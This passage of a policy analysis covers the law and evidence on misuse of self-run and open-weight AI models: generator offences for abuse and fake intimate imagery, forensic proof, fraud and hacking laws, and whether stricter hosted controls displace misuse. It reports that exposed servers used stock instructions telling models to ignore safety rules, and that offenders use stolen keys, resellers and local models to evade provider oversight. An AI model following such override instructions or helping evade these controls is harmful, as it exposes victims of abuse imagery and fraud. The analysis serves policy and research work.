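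The production charge matters most for self-run models, because anyone who generates an image at home has produced it. Anderegg argued that he had a right to produce obscene material at home as well as to possess it. His argument has some logic, since it would be odd to have a right to keep a drawing but not to make it. But the Supreme Court has refused to extend *Stanley* to people who import or transport obscene material for private use, and a court could treat production the same way. The appeal dealt only with possession, so it didn't settle the point.

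Courts have also upheld convictions for receiving obscene images. In the Eighth Circuit, Eddie Seaton challenged his conviction for receiving obscene anime pictures, arguing that they showed no real children. Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reports that the court rejected the argument because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional. An image from a hosted model reaches its user over the internet, so prosecutors could argue that the user received it. That argument would be harder to make if the user's own computer generated the picture, and prosecutors would have to rely on the production charge.

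### When is the tool itself illegal?

A generator offence makes it a crime to make, supply or sometimes just possess a tool for generating illegal images, so prosecutors don't need to find an actual image. Such a law could apply to a model on a user's own hardware before anyone uses it. But the same image model can illustrate a children's book and produce abuse imagery, so legislatures have had to decide what makes a tool criminal.

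Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" CSAM, or for facilitating its creation, and to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so it could be a complete model, a LoRA file or a website. The maximum sentence is five years.

A person who possesses a generator has a defence if they can prove either that someone sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Mai and colleagues are broadly right to describe the offence as based on the intention behind the tool, but possession depends on what somebody made or adapted the tool for. A collector who knowingly downloads a LoRA made for CSAM is therefore guilty even if he never runs it.

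Section 72 didn't take effect when the Act became law, and the official text still marked it as prospective in late August 2026. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contents page shows that the government has been bringing the Act into force in stages, so a lawyer would need to check whether a commencement order had brought section 72 into force by the date of the alleged offence.

The Act's separate offence for adult images has been in force since 29 June 2026. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person commits it by making, adapting or supplying a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was made, adapted or supplied for that use, so a seller can't escape liability simply by denying the intention. A defendant who took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual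 use has a defence. The maximum sentence is three years. The Home Office issued guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October.

This second offence doesn't cover possession. A man who downloads someone else's LoRA for making fake nudes doesn't commit it, though he commits the creation offence once he makes a fake nude of his colleague without her consent. If he trains the LoRA himself, he may already be guilty of making a generator, because the Act doesn't require him to supply it to anyone.

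The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful fake intimate images. The state attorney general enforces the act through civil penalties, so a violation isn't strictly a criminal offence. Tennessee's HB 0769, by contrast, makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce technology designed for creating CSAM.

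Minnesota's HF 1606 prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, software or other service from letting users "nudify" an image of an identifiable person, doing it for them, or advertising nudification. As introduced, the bill relied on civil lawsuits and penalties, not prison. It exempts services that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill" by a human creator.

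These laws differ in how they treat a general image model, a LoRA trained to make CSAM, and a website that alters photographs of adults to make them appear nude.

| Law and test | General image model | LoRA made for CSAM | Nudification website |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, CSAM: what the tool was made or adapted for | Not covered | Covered, including possession | Covered only if made or adapted for images of children |
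| England and Wales, adult images: how a reasonable person sees its purpose | Normally not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Texas: developer's sole intent | Not covered | Covered if that was the only intent; possession isn't | Covered if unlawful images are the only aim |
| Tennessee: design for CSAM | Not covered | Covered, including possession | Not covered unless designed for CSAM |
| Minnesota: what users can do with it | Depends on the service and how much skill it requires | Probably not covered by itself | Covered |

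Intent and design tests protect the developers of general models. In its factsheet, the British government states this aim explicitly and says the CSAM offence targets offenders who optimise models to produce abuse imagery. But under a test based on sole intent, the owner of a nudification website could add a tool for changing hair colour and argue that the site has another purpose. The reasonable-person test deals with this better, because a court can look at the site's name, its advertising and what its customers mostly do.

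Minnesota's approach avoids arguments about intent, and investigators can test a website by using it. Mai and colleagues cite a study in which Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) asked 155 face-swap services to put faces on nude images, and 70% did so. However, a general photo editor could break the law because of something its designers never wanted. The exemption may also apply to someone who has to install a program, choose a model and combine several files at home, if doing so takes enough skill. The developer of an open-weight model could also argue that it no longer controls the software once someone has downloaded it.

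Mai and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no prosecutions under generator laws in either country. The English offence for adult images had then been in force for only about four months. Prosecutors may also have little need for these laws when they find illegal images, because making CSAM in England carries up to ten years in prison, twice the maximum for possessing a generator.

### How cases begin without a host's logs

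Anderegg ran his model himself, according to the charges, but investigators found him through Meta after he allegedly sent an image to a minor on Instagram. Meta could flag the message without knowing which AI model had made the image. It alerted the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives providers' section 2258A reports, and this led to a search warrant and the discovery of the images on his devices, according to Techlicious.

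Cloud storage can expose a private user in a similar way, because the storage company has terms of service even if the AI model has none. In *United States v. Blocker*, a man objected to a search that began with files he had stored on Dropbox. The trial judge held that he had consented by accepting terms that allowed Dropbox to check for unlawful use. Blocker argued that people accept such fine print because they want the service. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit (2026) noted that three other appeals courts appeared to have found such terms too unclear to count as consent to a search involving a public body. A company's terms may therefore let it check files but not let the government search them without a warrant.

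Undercover work like that in the Maine case doesn't depend on a host either. Police may also find images when they seize a computer for another reason, or after a tip from someone who has seen the screen. The first tip about a fake nude of an adult often has to come from the person it depicts, who may not know the picture exists until somebody shares it.

The Crime and Policing Act also lets British border officers make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains CSAM. Software can then check the device against a police database of known images in about 15 seconds. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% yielded useful intelligence, but the sample was small and about a fifth of the people asked had refused.

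The scan detects only images already in the database, so it wouldn't recognise a newly generated one. But a traveller who refuses without a reasonable excuse to unlock a device commits an offence, and officers can seize the device for a full forensic examination.

Most of these routes depend on the offender contacting someone, storing something with a company or already being under suspicion, so they work better for finding people who distribute images than people who only make them. Investigations can also be difficult when a company hosts the model. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymous accounts, platform data and international borders can hinder British investigations of images made with Grok.

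### What can a seized computer prove?

Once police have the computer, they may not need a host's logs, because the computer can contain the generated pictures, the source photographs, the model, file dates and sometimes the prompts. In a 2024 filing, prosecutors said Anderegg's laptop showed he had used very specific prompts. A surviving watermark may also link a picture to a model on the same disk.

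Prosecutors have to prove that an image of an adult shows a real person. That is fairly simple when somebody has altered a photograph of the colleague, because her face is still in it. A fully synthetic picture may only resemble her, and Mai and colleagues found no guidance on how close the resemblance has to be. Face-comparison software doesn't always match human judgement, and a picture may not show a face at all.

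A case about the tool itself is harder to prove. If police find an image model on a laptop with no prompts or pictures, they may be able to show that it *can* produce CSAM, but so can some general models that people use lawfully. To show that the model was made for that purpose, prosecutors could use where it circulated, how it was advertised, or its filename. Training software also often records settings and descriptions of the training images inside a LoRA file. These records can help, but researchers don't yet know how reliably they indicate the file's purpose.

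Another approach is to prove what the model was trained on. A "membership inference" test checks whether a model responds to a particular picture as if that picture had been in its training data. These tests aren't yet accurate enough for routine use in court. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of models not trained on the picture would produce 100 false accusations if run on 10,000 such models. The tests work better on small fine-tuned models trained on few pictures, such as many of the LoRAs at issue.

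Investigators also need to know which picture to test for. They could instead test whether the model learned a particular person's appearance, but that alone wouldn't be enough, since somebody might train a LoRA on family photographs to make birthday cards. For a generator of fake nudes, they may have to show that the training combined the person's identity with sexual imagery, which Mai and colleagues regard as an unsolved technical problem.

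Some newer methods examine a model without generating images. One feeds random noise through the model and its LoRA, then uses the pattern of internal activity to determine whether the LoRA specialises in CSAM, so investigators don't have to create or view more abuse imagery. This method can identify a category of content but not whose face a LoRA reproduces, and a prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that it is reliable.

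The law is most awkward to apply when a tool is built from several parts that are harmless separately. A general photo-editing program and a LoRA that reproduces one woman's face may both have ordinary uses, but together they can produce fake nudes of her. English law covers things that "facilitate" the creation of illegal images, so a single component can count as a generator. The prosecution still has to show that somebody made, adapted or supplied it for that purpose. If the user only downloaded both parts, the better charge is usually for the picture he made.

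Measuring "uplift" might help to identify whether the original model or the LoRA is responsible. An expert would compare what the model can do with and without the LoRA. If the model can make illegal images only with the LoRA, that suggests the LoRA is specialised for making them. The evidence is much weaker if the original model could already make them just as well.

Prosecutors could avoid some of these questions if the model file counted as an illegal image. US Department of Justice guidance treats data that someone can convert into a visual image as equivalent to that image. This makes sense for a zip file, because opening it recovers the same picture every time, but a model rarely stores its training pictures in a recoverable form. In one study cited by Mai and colleagues, researchers examined 350,000 of the most-duplicated training images and recovered near copies of 109, or about 0.03%.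 The result might differ for a LoRA trained on a handful of pictures, but a court would need evidence that someone could recover an illegal image from that file.

### Who may test a model?

A tester who checks whether a model can produce CSAM by prompting it to do so creates an illegal image if the model complies. A minister told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted for this, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The generator offences already include a defence for police investigating crime, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom, but not for AI companies or universities.

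Section 111 of the 2026 Act allows the government to authorise other organisations to test models under strict conditions. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes a plan to let technology companies and child safety charities check models before release. Ministers must set this up through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve in draft, according to the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Mai and colleagues reported that the defence wasn't yet operational. The United States has no comparable exemption.

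For now, many researchers test their methods on substitutes, such as lawful images of adults. They can't be sure that a detector that works on those will also work on a model made for CSAM. If prosecutors rely on such a detector, the defence can point out that its inventors never tested it on the kind of material in the case.

### Does the same approach work for fraud and hacking?

Fraud law applies whether or not a provider is involved, and whatever tool the criminal used. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person in England and Wales commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. A scammer who pretends to be a pensioner's bank in an email is guilty even if the pensioner deletes it. US wire fraud law also covers schemes that fail.

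England and Wales have long had laws against tools for these crimes. Section 6 of the Fraud Act makes it an offence to possess an article for use in fraud, including a program or electronic data. The test is the possessor's intent, so an unmodified language model on a scammer's laptop could qualify, though prosecutors would want other evidence of fraud, such as a list of victims or a script for impersonating a bank. By contrast, a general image model doesn't become a CSA image-generator just because its owner has bad intentions.

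Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers making, supplying or obtaining tools for hacking, though the required state of mind varies. Supplying a tool can be an offence if the supplier believes that someone is likely to use it for hacking. This makes the section broader than the new CSAM offence, and it may concern people who share security software, since defenders and attackers use many of the same tools. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no general ban on possessing hacking tools.

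Fraud and hacking are easier to discover than an illegal picture on a private disk because they usually have a victim who notices something. A fraud victim has a bank statement showing the payment, and the scammer needs somewhere to receive the money. A hacked company may have logs of the intrusion. Police can follow this evidence without knowing that the criminal used AI.

Investigators may still struggle to connect the crimes or prove who committed them. Suppose a scammer uses a self-run model to imitate relatives' voices and steals £200 from each of 500 people. The losses total £100,000, but each police force may see only a few small thefts. If the scammer had used a hosted model, the company might have found all 500 scripts under one account, along with instructions that proved the deception was deliberate. Without that record, investigators have to match phone numbers and bank accounts,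 some of which may belong to people whose identities the scammer has stolen.

The absence of a provider matters more before an attack happens. When Anthropic caught users developing malware with Claude, it could ban them without waiting for an attack. Someone who writes malware with a self-run model may already be breaking section 3A, but whoever runs the network the malware attacks is likely to be the first to find out.

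## Does misuse move to open weights when hosted services tighten?

When Anthropic bans someone for developing malware, that person may give up, open another account, buy stolen access or download an open-weight model. The ban achieves least if they switch to a model that nobody monitors. The main public reports on AI misuse show that criminals do use open-weight models, and that many offenders involved in child abuse imagery choose them to avoid being traced by a host. The reports don't show that stricter hosts drove offenders to open weights, and much of the evidence on cyberattacks is of people regaining access to hosted models.

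### What would count as displacement?

Displacement is the movement of blocked misuse from one tool or service to another. Criminologists use the word similarly for burglars who go to the next street when police patrol the first. People who argue that stricter hosting just pushes misuse onto private computers are usually making three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
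|---|---|
| People misuse open-weight models | Verified cases |
| They choose these models to avoid oversight | Evidence of their motives, and some way to rule out other reasons such as price |
| Stricter controls on hosted models cause them to move | A comparison between what people did after the controls changed and what they would have done otherwise |

There is little doubt that people misuse open-weight models. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg made thousands of illegal images with Stable Diffusion, and police have found similar material elsewhere. It is harder to establish that people choose these models to avoid restrictions on hosted services, because the models have other attractions. A fraudster may pick one because it is free, and someone making illegal images may want a model they can fine-tune.

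It is even harder to show that tighter controls on hosted services cause misuse to move to open-weight models. Suppose the big hosts tighten their controls in March, and the number of known crimes involving open-weight models doubles by September. If open models also got better and cheaper over those six months, and more people of every kind started using them, the number might have doubled anyway. Some people who misuse open-weight models also never used a hosted service like ChatGPT, so stricter filters there did not cause them to switch.

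### A simple model of displacement

Suppose a hosted service introduces a control that blocks a share *b* of the misuse on it. A share *m* of the blocked attempts moves to some other tool, and each attempt that moves does *r* times the harm it would have done on the hosted service. If the original harm was 1, the harm afterwards is (1 − b) from the attempts that the host still misses, plus bmr from the attempts that moved. The net reduction is the difference:

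1 − [(1 − b) + bmr] = b(1 − mr)

In an example with invented numbers, users make 1,000 attempts and the new control blocks 600 of them (b = 0.6). Half of the 600 move elsewhere (m = 0.5), and each of those 300 does 80% of the original harm (r = 0.8), perhaps because the other tool gives poorer results. The 300 moved attempts do as much harm as 240 of the originals, which brings the total to 640 with the 400 that the host didn't block. The control has reduced harm by 36%, although the host's figures would show a 60% fall.

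The next table keeps b at 0.6 and varies the other two. These numbers are also invented.

| Share that moves (m) | Relative harm (r) | mr | Net change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Falls by 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Falls by 36% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | Falls by 12% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 | None |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 | Rises by 21% |

The benefit is zero when mr = 1, however much misuse the host blocks. Because m can't be more than 1, this happens only if moved attempts do at least as much harm as before. If a private computer is a worse substitute for a hosted service, so that moved attempts do less harm, blocking misuse on the hosted service always helps, even if everybody moves.

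But r can easily be more than 1. When a model runs on the user's own hardware, nobody counts attempts or suspends accounts, so one blocked request may turn into many successful ones. Suppose a man who would have made one fake nude on a hosted service installs an image model and makes 50. If each picture does the same harm, r is 50, and the whole benefit disappears if only one in 50 blocked attempts moves (m = 0.02). Police also lose the host's logs, which would have helped identify him.

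The model of displacement should also specify where misuse moves. It could move to a laxer hosted service, a stolen account or a private computer, and only the last involves no company. Suppose that, of the 300 moved attempts, 150 go to a laxer service and 90 to stolen accounts, each doing 0.9 times the original harm, while 60 go to self-run models, each doing 0.4 times the original harm. The total is still 240 (135 + 81 + 24). In this invented case, displacement cancels 40% of the control's benefit, but self-run models account for only a tenth of the displaced harm, and a restriction on open weights would barely affect the rest.

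### Cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks, originally built for authorised security tests, let an AI model search for weaknesses and try attacks with little human help.

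The NCSC named both resellers and open models as routes but didn't say what proportion of attackers used each. An attacker who buys from a reseller is still using a hosted model, through somebody else's account. An attacker who uses an open model may be running it at home, but may equally be renting GPUs or paying an inference host. The agency also didn't attribute the rise to stricter hosting. Falling costs and easily available frameworks would have attracted attackers even if no host had changed its rules.

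Criminals who want a private model may end up using a hosted one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) found that Xanthorox, an underground hacking toolkit, relied on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini. Its sellers had advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI", so customers who thought they were avoiding the big AI companies were sending those companies their requests. Google disabled the accounts it had identified.

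The advertisement is decent evidence that some criminals want to avoid oversight, since the seller expected privacy to attract buyers. Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes more broadly that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on mature commercial ones instead. That may be right, but the Xanthorox case is weak support for it, because Google could expose this toolkit only because it used Gemini, and a competitor running on open weights would have sent Google nothing to investigate.

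Google's May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a more organised trade, in which state-linked and criminal groups sought anonymous access to the best commercial models through automated sign-ups, pooled accounts and relays that hide users' identities. The February edition had already reported a black market in stolen API keys. These groups apparently think commercial models are worth considerable trouble, even though open ones are free. In the displacement model, much of their m moves from one hosted account to another.

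Bans are only one reason for this trade. Some buyers want to avoid paying, and others live where the companies don't offer their models. Google links both of the groups it describes in most detail to China, where Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude. A group that could never open an ordinary account isn't necessarily reacting to a new control.

Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used a hosted model or an open-weight one run on the attacker's own hardware, because the resulting code can look the same. Google found criminals planning a mass attack through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration program. Their code had signs of AI authorship, such as tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped and didn't believe it was Gemini, but it didn't identify the model.

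Some attacks also work better with a hosted model. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and gets back instructions for operating the phone. A large model won't fit on most phones. The attackers could run one on their own server, but traffic to that server would look much more suspicious than traffic to Google, and defenders could find and block it.

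### What 175,108 exposed computers can and can't show

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* is the largest survey of models running outside the big AI companies. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to find computers running Ollama, a popular program for using models at home. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it is on, but an owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. Over 293 days, the scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries.

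Most of these machines weren't permanent services. 36% appeared in the scans only once, while another 13% appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of the observations. Some were also outside people's homes. SentinelLABS found about a third on the networks of the largest cloud companies and another third on telecom and residential networks. It couldn't classify 16%.

The researchers recorded which models the machines offered, not what people asked them to do, so none of this measures misuse. The nearest thing to evidence of intent is that at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, since the scans could read only the instructions that a host revealed. But a novelist or a security tester might use the same instructions, so those 201 aren't confirmed cases of abuse.

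The survey undercounts self-run models because anyone who installs Ollama and keeps the default setting never appears in it. The scans miss most private users, including anyone trying to hide, and mainly find people who were careless or wanted to share.

The exposed machines give blocked users an alternative to hosted services. A stranger could send requests to somebody else's computer without opening an account, paying or being refused by a host's filters, while the owner pays for the electricity. If the stranger also used the computer to pass on attack traffic, police might trace the attack to the owner's address and suspect the wrong person, much as a stolen API key leads them to the person it was stolen from. SentinelLABS presents this as an opportunity for criminals but doesn't report how many have used it.

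### Fraud and influence operations

The evidence is thinner and mostly concerns hosted tools. In November 2025 Google found a phishing kit, a ready-made fake website for stealing passwords, that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded its makers probably built it with Lovable, a hosted service that writes web applications, because the kit still loaded images from Lovable's servers. A similar kit made with a self-run model might not have contained such an obvious clue.

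State-linked propagandists from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia used Gemini for research, drafting and translation. In both 2026 editions of its report, Google said it hadn't found the resulting text in circulation and that the campaigns had made no breakthrough. It did find a pro-Russian operation that had apparently cloned a real journalist's voice and added the fake narration to a genuine news video. Google didn't name the tool, so the operation could have used either a hosted service or an open-weight model.

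Displacement may also be small because hosts usually answer requests that look ordinary, such as one for a polite email from a bank or a translation of a political article. If a host blocks only 5% of such requests, then b is 0.05 and at most one attempt in 20 can move elsewhere, and a person whose other 19 attempts succeed has no need to learn how to run a model.

### Sexual imagery

The amount of AI-generated child abuse material that investigators find is rising quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 videos in 2024 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

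Press reports described this as a 40% increase, but that figure understates the rise because it compares six months with twelve. The monthly average nearly tripled, from 376 to about 1,050. Some of the rise could come from where the IWF looked, since its analysts search for material as well as responding to reports, and one busy forum can supply a large part of a year's total. However, analysts label an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so they probably miss more AI-generated images as these become more realistic.

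Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, received more reports from children about faked images of themselves by early October 2026 than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Because these reports come from children and don't depend on where analysts search, they make it harder to dismiss the rise as a product of better searching. But neither the children's reports nor the analysts' count can show whether the people responsible used hosted or open-weight models, or whether a host had turned them away.

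The best available evidence that people choose open weights to avoid oversight comes mainly from dark-web forums. The IWF calls open-source models "the tool of choice" for offenders. Its analysts have seen forum members warn each other against cloud-based models, citing surveillance, data retention and the risk of being identified. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud-based models.

Europol (2026), a partly redacted technical report from March, describes similar behaviour. Most of the advice Europol saw was to run models only locally. One forum devoted to AI-generated abuse material doesn't allow members to request online generators. The forum had more than 165,000 registered accounts on 6 March, although one person can register several accounts and many may be inactive.

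These offenders were explaining their choices to each other and had no obvious reason to lie. The two organisations' findings aren't entirely independent, because Europol lists earlier IWF reports among its sources, but Europol also drew on research by an INTERPOL group. A more serious limitation is that members of dark-web forums already care a great deal about anonymity, so they may behave quite differently from somebody who types a request into the first website they find.

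It is unclear whether this amounts to displacement, because many forum members may have used open models from the beginning. One of the most popular base models among them dates from 2022, and Europol reports that people still use it because it suits beginners and weak computers. A new filter on a hosted service would not affect members who never used such services.

However, the forums' rules make sense only because hosts keep logs and report people. An offender who avoids ChatGPT for that reason never makes an attempt there, so stricter hosting could be sending people to open weights without leaving any evidence that a host like OpenAI could collect. If so, the cause is the whole system of logs and reporting that has existed for years. The next improvement to a filter wouldn't necessarily push out many more people, because those who fear being traced have already left.

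More casual users seem to care about convenience. The IWF cites a Guardian report on a study which estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Most forum members avoided Grok as too risky, although one claimed in January 2026 to have used it for 16 images, three of which were illegal in the UK. The IWF couldn't verify the claim. The much larger number of images made outside the forums suggests that a well-known hosted service with weak controls attracts many people who hadn't made the effort to install a model. The estimate doesn't show how many of them would have installed one if Grok had refused.

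People refused by hosted services might not have needed to run open-weight models themselves. Mai and colleagues cite an estimate that nudification websites receive over 40 million unique visitors a month. The estimate counts visitors, not images, and may count someone who uses three sites three times. But 70% of the 155 face-swap services that Daffalla, Chao and Zeng tested did put faces on nude images. If ChatGPT refuses to make a fake nude of a colleague, a man can find a website that will make one in less time than he would need to set up a model at home. Many of these sites probably run open-weight models, but when misuse moves to them, the law still has an operator to pursue.

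In October 2026 Futurism blamed open-weight models for a surge in abuse material. The article, *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026), relies on a Bloomberg feature. It cites the child-safety expert Rebecca Portnoff, who says offenders now use more than 500 open-source models, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. Tangermann attributes the figure to her and not to a published study, so it's unclear whether Portnoff would count ten fine-tuned versions of one model as ten models or as one. The number of open models for every purpose also grew enormously in those two years.

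Tangermann adds that reports of AI-generated abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children rose from 67,000 in 2024 to over 1.5 million in 2025. Companies send most such reports, and none come from a private computer. The total can jump because one large company starts scanning more files, so it is a poor measure of what people do with models they run themselves. Tangermann is right, though, that these models are hard to oversee.

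### Who can see what

Every source in this debate sees part of the problem, and most have an interest in how people understand it.

| Source | What it sees | What it misses | Its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google | Accounts on their own models | Rivals' users and self-run models | Both sell hosted models; Google also sells security services |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Computers open to the internet | Private computers, and what people ask the models | Both sell security products |
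| NCSC | Attacks that organisations notice and report | Unnoticed attacks, and often the model behind them | Wants organisations to improve their security |
| IWF and Europol | Forums, websites and material from investigations | Offline and encrypted activity | The IWF campaigns for stricter rules; Europol supports police |

A finding can be true even if its source has an interest in the subject. Google had little to gain from revealing that criminals were reselling Gemini, which makes the Xanthorox finding more believable. But gaps in the evidence skew it in predictable directions. Company reports make misuse seem to happen mostly on hosted models, while studies of dark-web forums make it seem to happen mostly on private computers. Anthropic's data on 832 banned accounts, for example, can't show what those users did next. Averaging the two kinds of evidence wouldn't correct the skew, because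 nobody knows how many people misuse models in either setting.

New controls also change the figures that people use to judge them. If a host detects 1,000 abusive requests in one month and 400 the next, some users may have given up, moved to open weights, or learned to phrase their requests more carefully. If the host improves its detection at the same time, the number of abusive requests it detects can increase even if misuse falls.

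### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. The IWF, citing a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the same estimate for the models that concern it, and notes that experts expect the gap to narrow. Researchers told CBS News that China's open-weight models are helping the country catch up with the United States (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, 2026).

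A smaller gap tends to raise both m and r, because people have more reason to switch when the alternative is nearly as good, and those who switch can do more harm with it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that b is 0.6 and m is 0.5. While the open models are much worse, r might be 0.2, and the control reduces harm by 54%. Once they catch up and r reaches 0.9, the reduction is 33%. When hosts block a newly dangerous ability that open models acquire several months later, the delay can still be valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the ability would expose.

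That gap is between the best models, which don't fit on a gaming PC. In the Ollama survey, the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model files used heavy compression to save memory. Someone who switches from a leading hosted model to one on a home computer therefore falls back much further than several months. Renting better hardware would involve a company again.

How much the gap matters depends on the crime. It matters very little for sexual imagery, because a model from 2022 is already enough to do serious harm, and a user at home can fine-tune it in ways that a host wouldn't allow. An r above 1 is quite plausible for this crime. Writing fraudulent emails doesn't take a leading model either.

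For cyberattacks, the answer depends more on the kind of attack. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so a cheap open model may be good enough for many of them, with r close to 1. Finding a new flaw in well-tested software is harder, which gives attackers more reason to seek out the best hosted model and fits the trade in premium accounts. But the hosted model's advantage can be short-lived. When Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities that led to the suspension of Fable 5, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found them too.

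### What study would settle it?

To test whether stricter hosted controls push misuse elsewhere, researchers need a change in those controls that affects some people and not others, and a measure of what both groups do on other services and models. Suppose a large image service introduces a strict filter in half of its countries in March and in the rest in September, and researchers track visits to nudification sites and downloads of certain open-weight models. In this invented example, monthly downloads rise before September from 100,000 to 130,000 in the countries that got the filter first, and from 100,000 to 120,000 in the others. Since downloads rose by 20,000 without the filter, 20,000 of the first group's extra downloads would probably have happened anyway, and the filter may have caused the remaining 10,000.

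The countries would have to be similar, and users in both groups would have to be unable to get around the difference by faking their location. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of misuse, since most people who download a model have no criminal purpose. Researchers could improve on this by comparing downloads of files made for abuse with downloads of files for landscapes or cartoons on the same site.

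On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would respond to attempts to find child abuse material with a warning, delete the conversation and suspend access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeat offenders may lose their accounts, and OpenAI may report them to the authorities. Researchers could check whether activity on forums or nudification sites changed in the weeks after the announcement.

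A before-and-after comparison would still be hard to interpret. In the same announcement, OpenAI released a free tool that helps other companies detect abuse images, so rival services may have tightened at about the same time. The results would be clearer if OpenAI introduced the warnings at randomly chosen times for different users. It would still block everyone's illegal requests, and only the message and the suspension would vary. OpenAI could then compare how often each group tried again, but it would need outside data to learn where the users who stopped trying went.

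Researchers could also survey offenders. This is feasible, because the Finnish organisation Protect Children received 5,171 responses to an anonymous survey of people who search for abuse material on the dark web. A similar survey could ask whether a hosted service had ever refused their requests or suspended their accounts, and what they did next. Respondents may not be typical, and some will lie, but their answers would give a rough estimate of m.

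The most direct evidence may be on computers that police have already seized. A host has a record of when it suspended an account, and the files on a computer can show when its owner first installed a local model. If many people installed one in the week after a suspension, and similar users who kept their accounts didn't, that would be good evidence of displacement. But it would cover only people the police caught, and it would depend on investigators recording when the model was installed, which they may have no reason to do when the pictures alone are enough for a conviction.

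## Which intermediaries can still be made to act?

When a hosted service refuses a request and the user turns to open weights, other companies are usually still involved. Suppose a man trains a LoRA on 20 photographs of a colleague and uploads it to a model-sharing site. Someone else who knows her downloads it, makes fake nudes of her on his own computer and posts them on a forum. The sharing site stored the LoRA, a payment company may have processed the site's income, and the forum published the pictures.

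These companies can make the LoRA harder to find or take the pictures down, and some have legal reasons to do so, but none of them can see the second man making the pictures.

| Intermediary | Legal reason to act | What it can see | How a user avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Its own terms; notices of illegal content; California's AB 853 from January 2027 | Files, descriptions, download counts, the uploader's account | Another repository, or a copy from a friend |
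| Payment company | Its contract with the merchant | Who the merchant is and what customers pay | Free downloads or cryptocurrency |
| Inference host | Its terms, the model licence and general law | Often prompts and outputs | Another host, or a private computer |
| App store | Its contract with the app's developer | The app, its description and its reviews | A website, or software installed directly |
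| Cloud company renting out GPUs | Its terms; sanctions and export rules | The customer's account and machine use | Buying a GPU |
| Platform where pictures appear | Removal duties in US, UK and EU law | The picture and the account that posted it | Another platform, or never sharing the picture |

### What the repositories were hosting

The best evidence on repositories comes from Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They used the API of Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to collect every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Four in five of the models were LoRAs. Uploaders applied the tag loosely, including to one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

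The researchers also collected 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open image models, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They identified by hand about 2,080 that were meant to imitate a real person. Of these, 96% imitated women, and all but 197 were on Civitai.

Hawkins and colleagues judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description, and for ethical reasons generated no images, so the larger figure is not a count of fake-nude generators. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had "nude". Those percentages probably understate the problem, because Civitai's rules already forbade sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. Downloads also don't measure how many images people made, since one person might download a LoRA and never use it, and another might make a thousand images with it.

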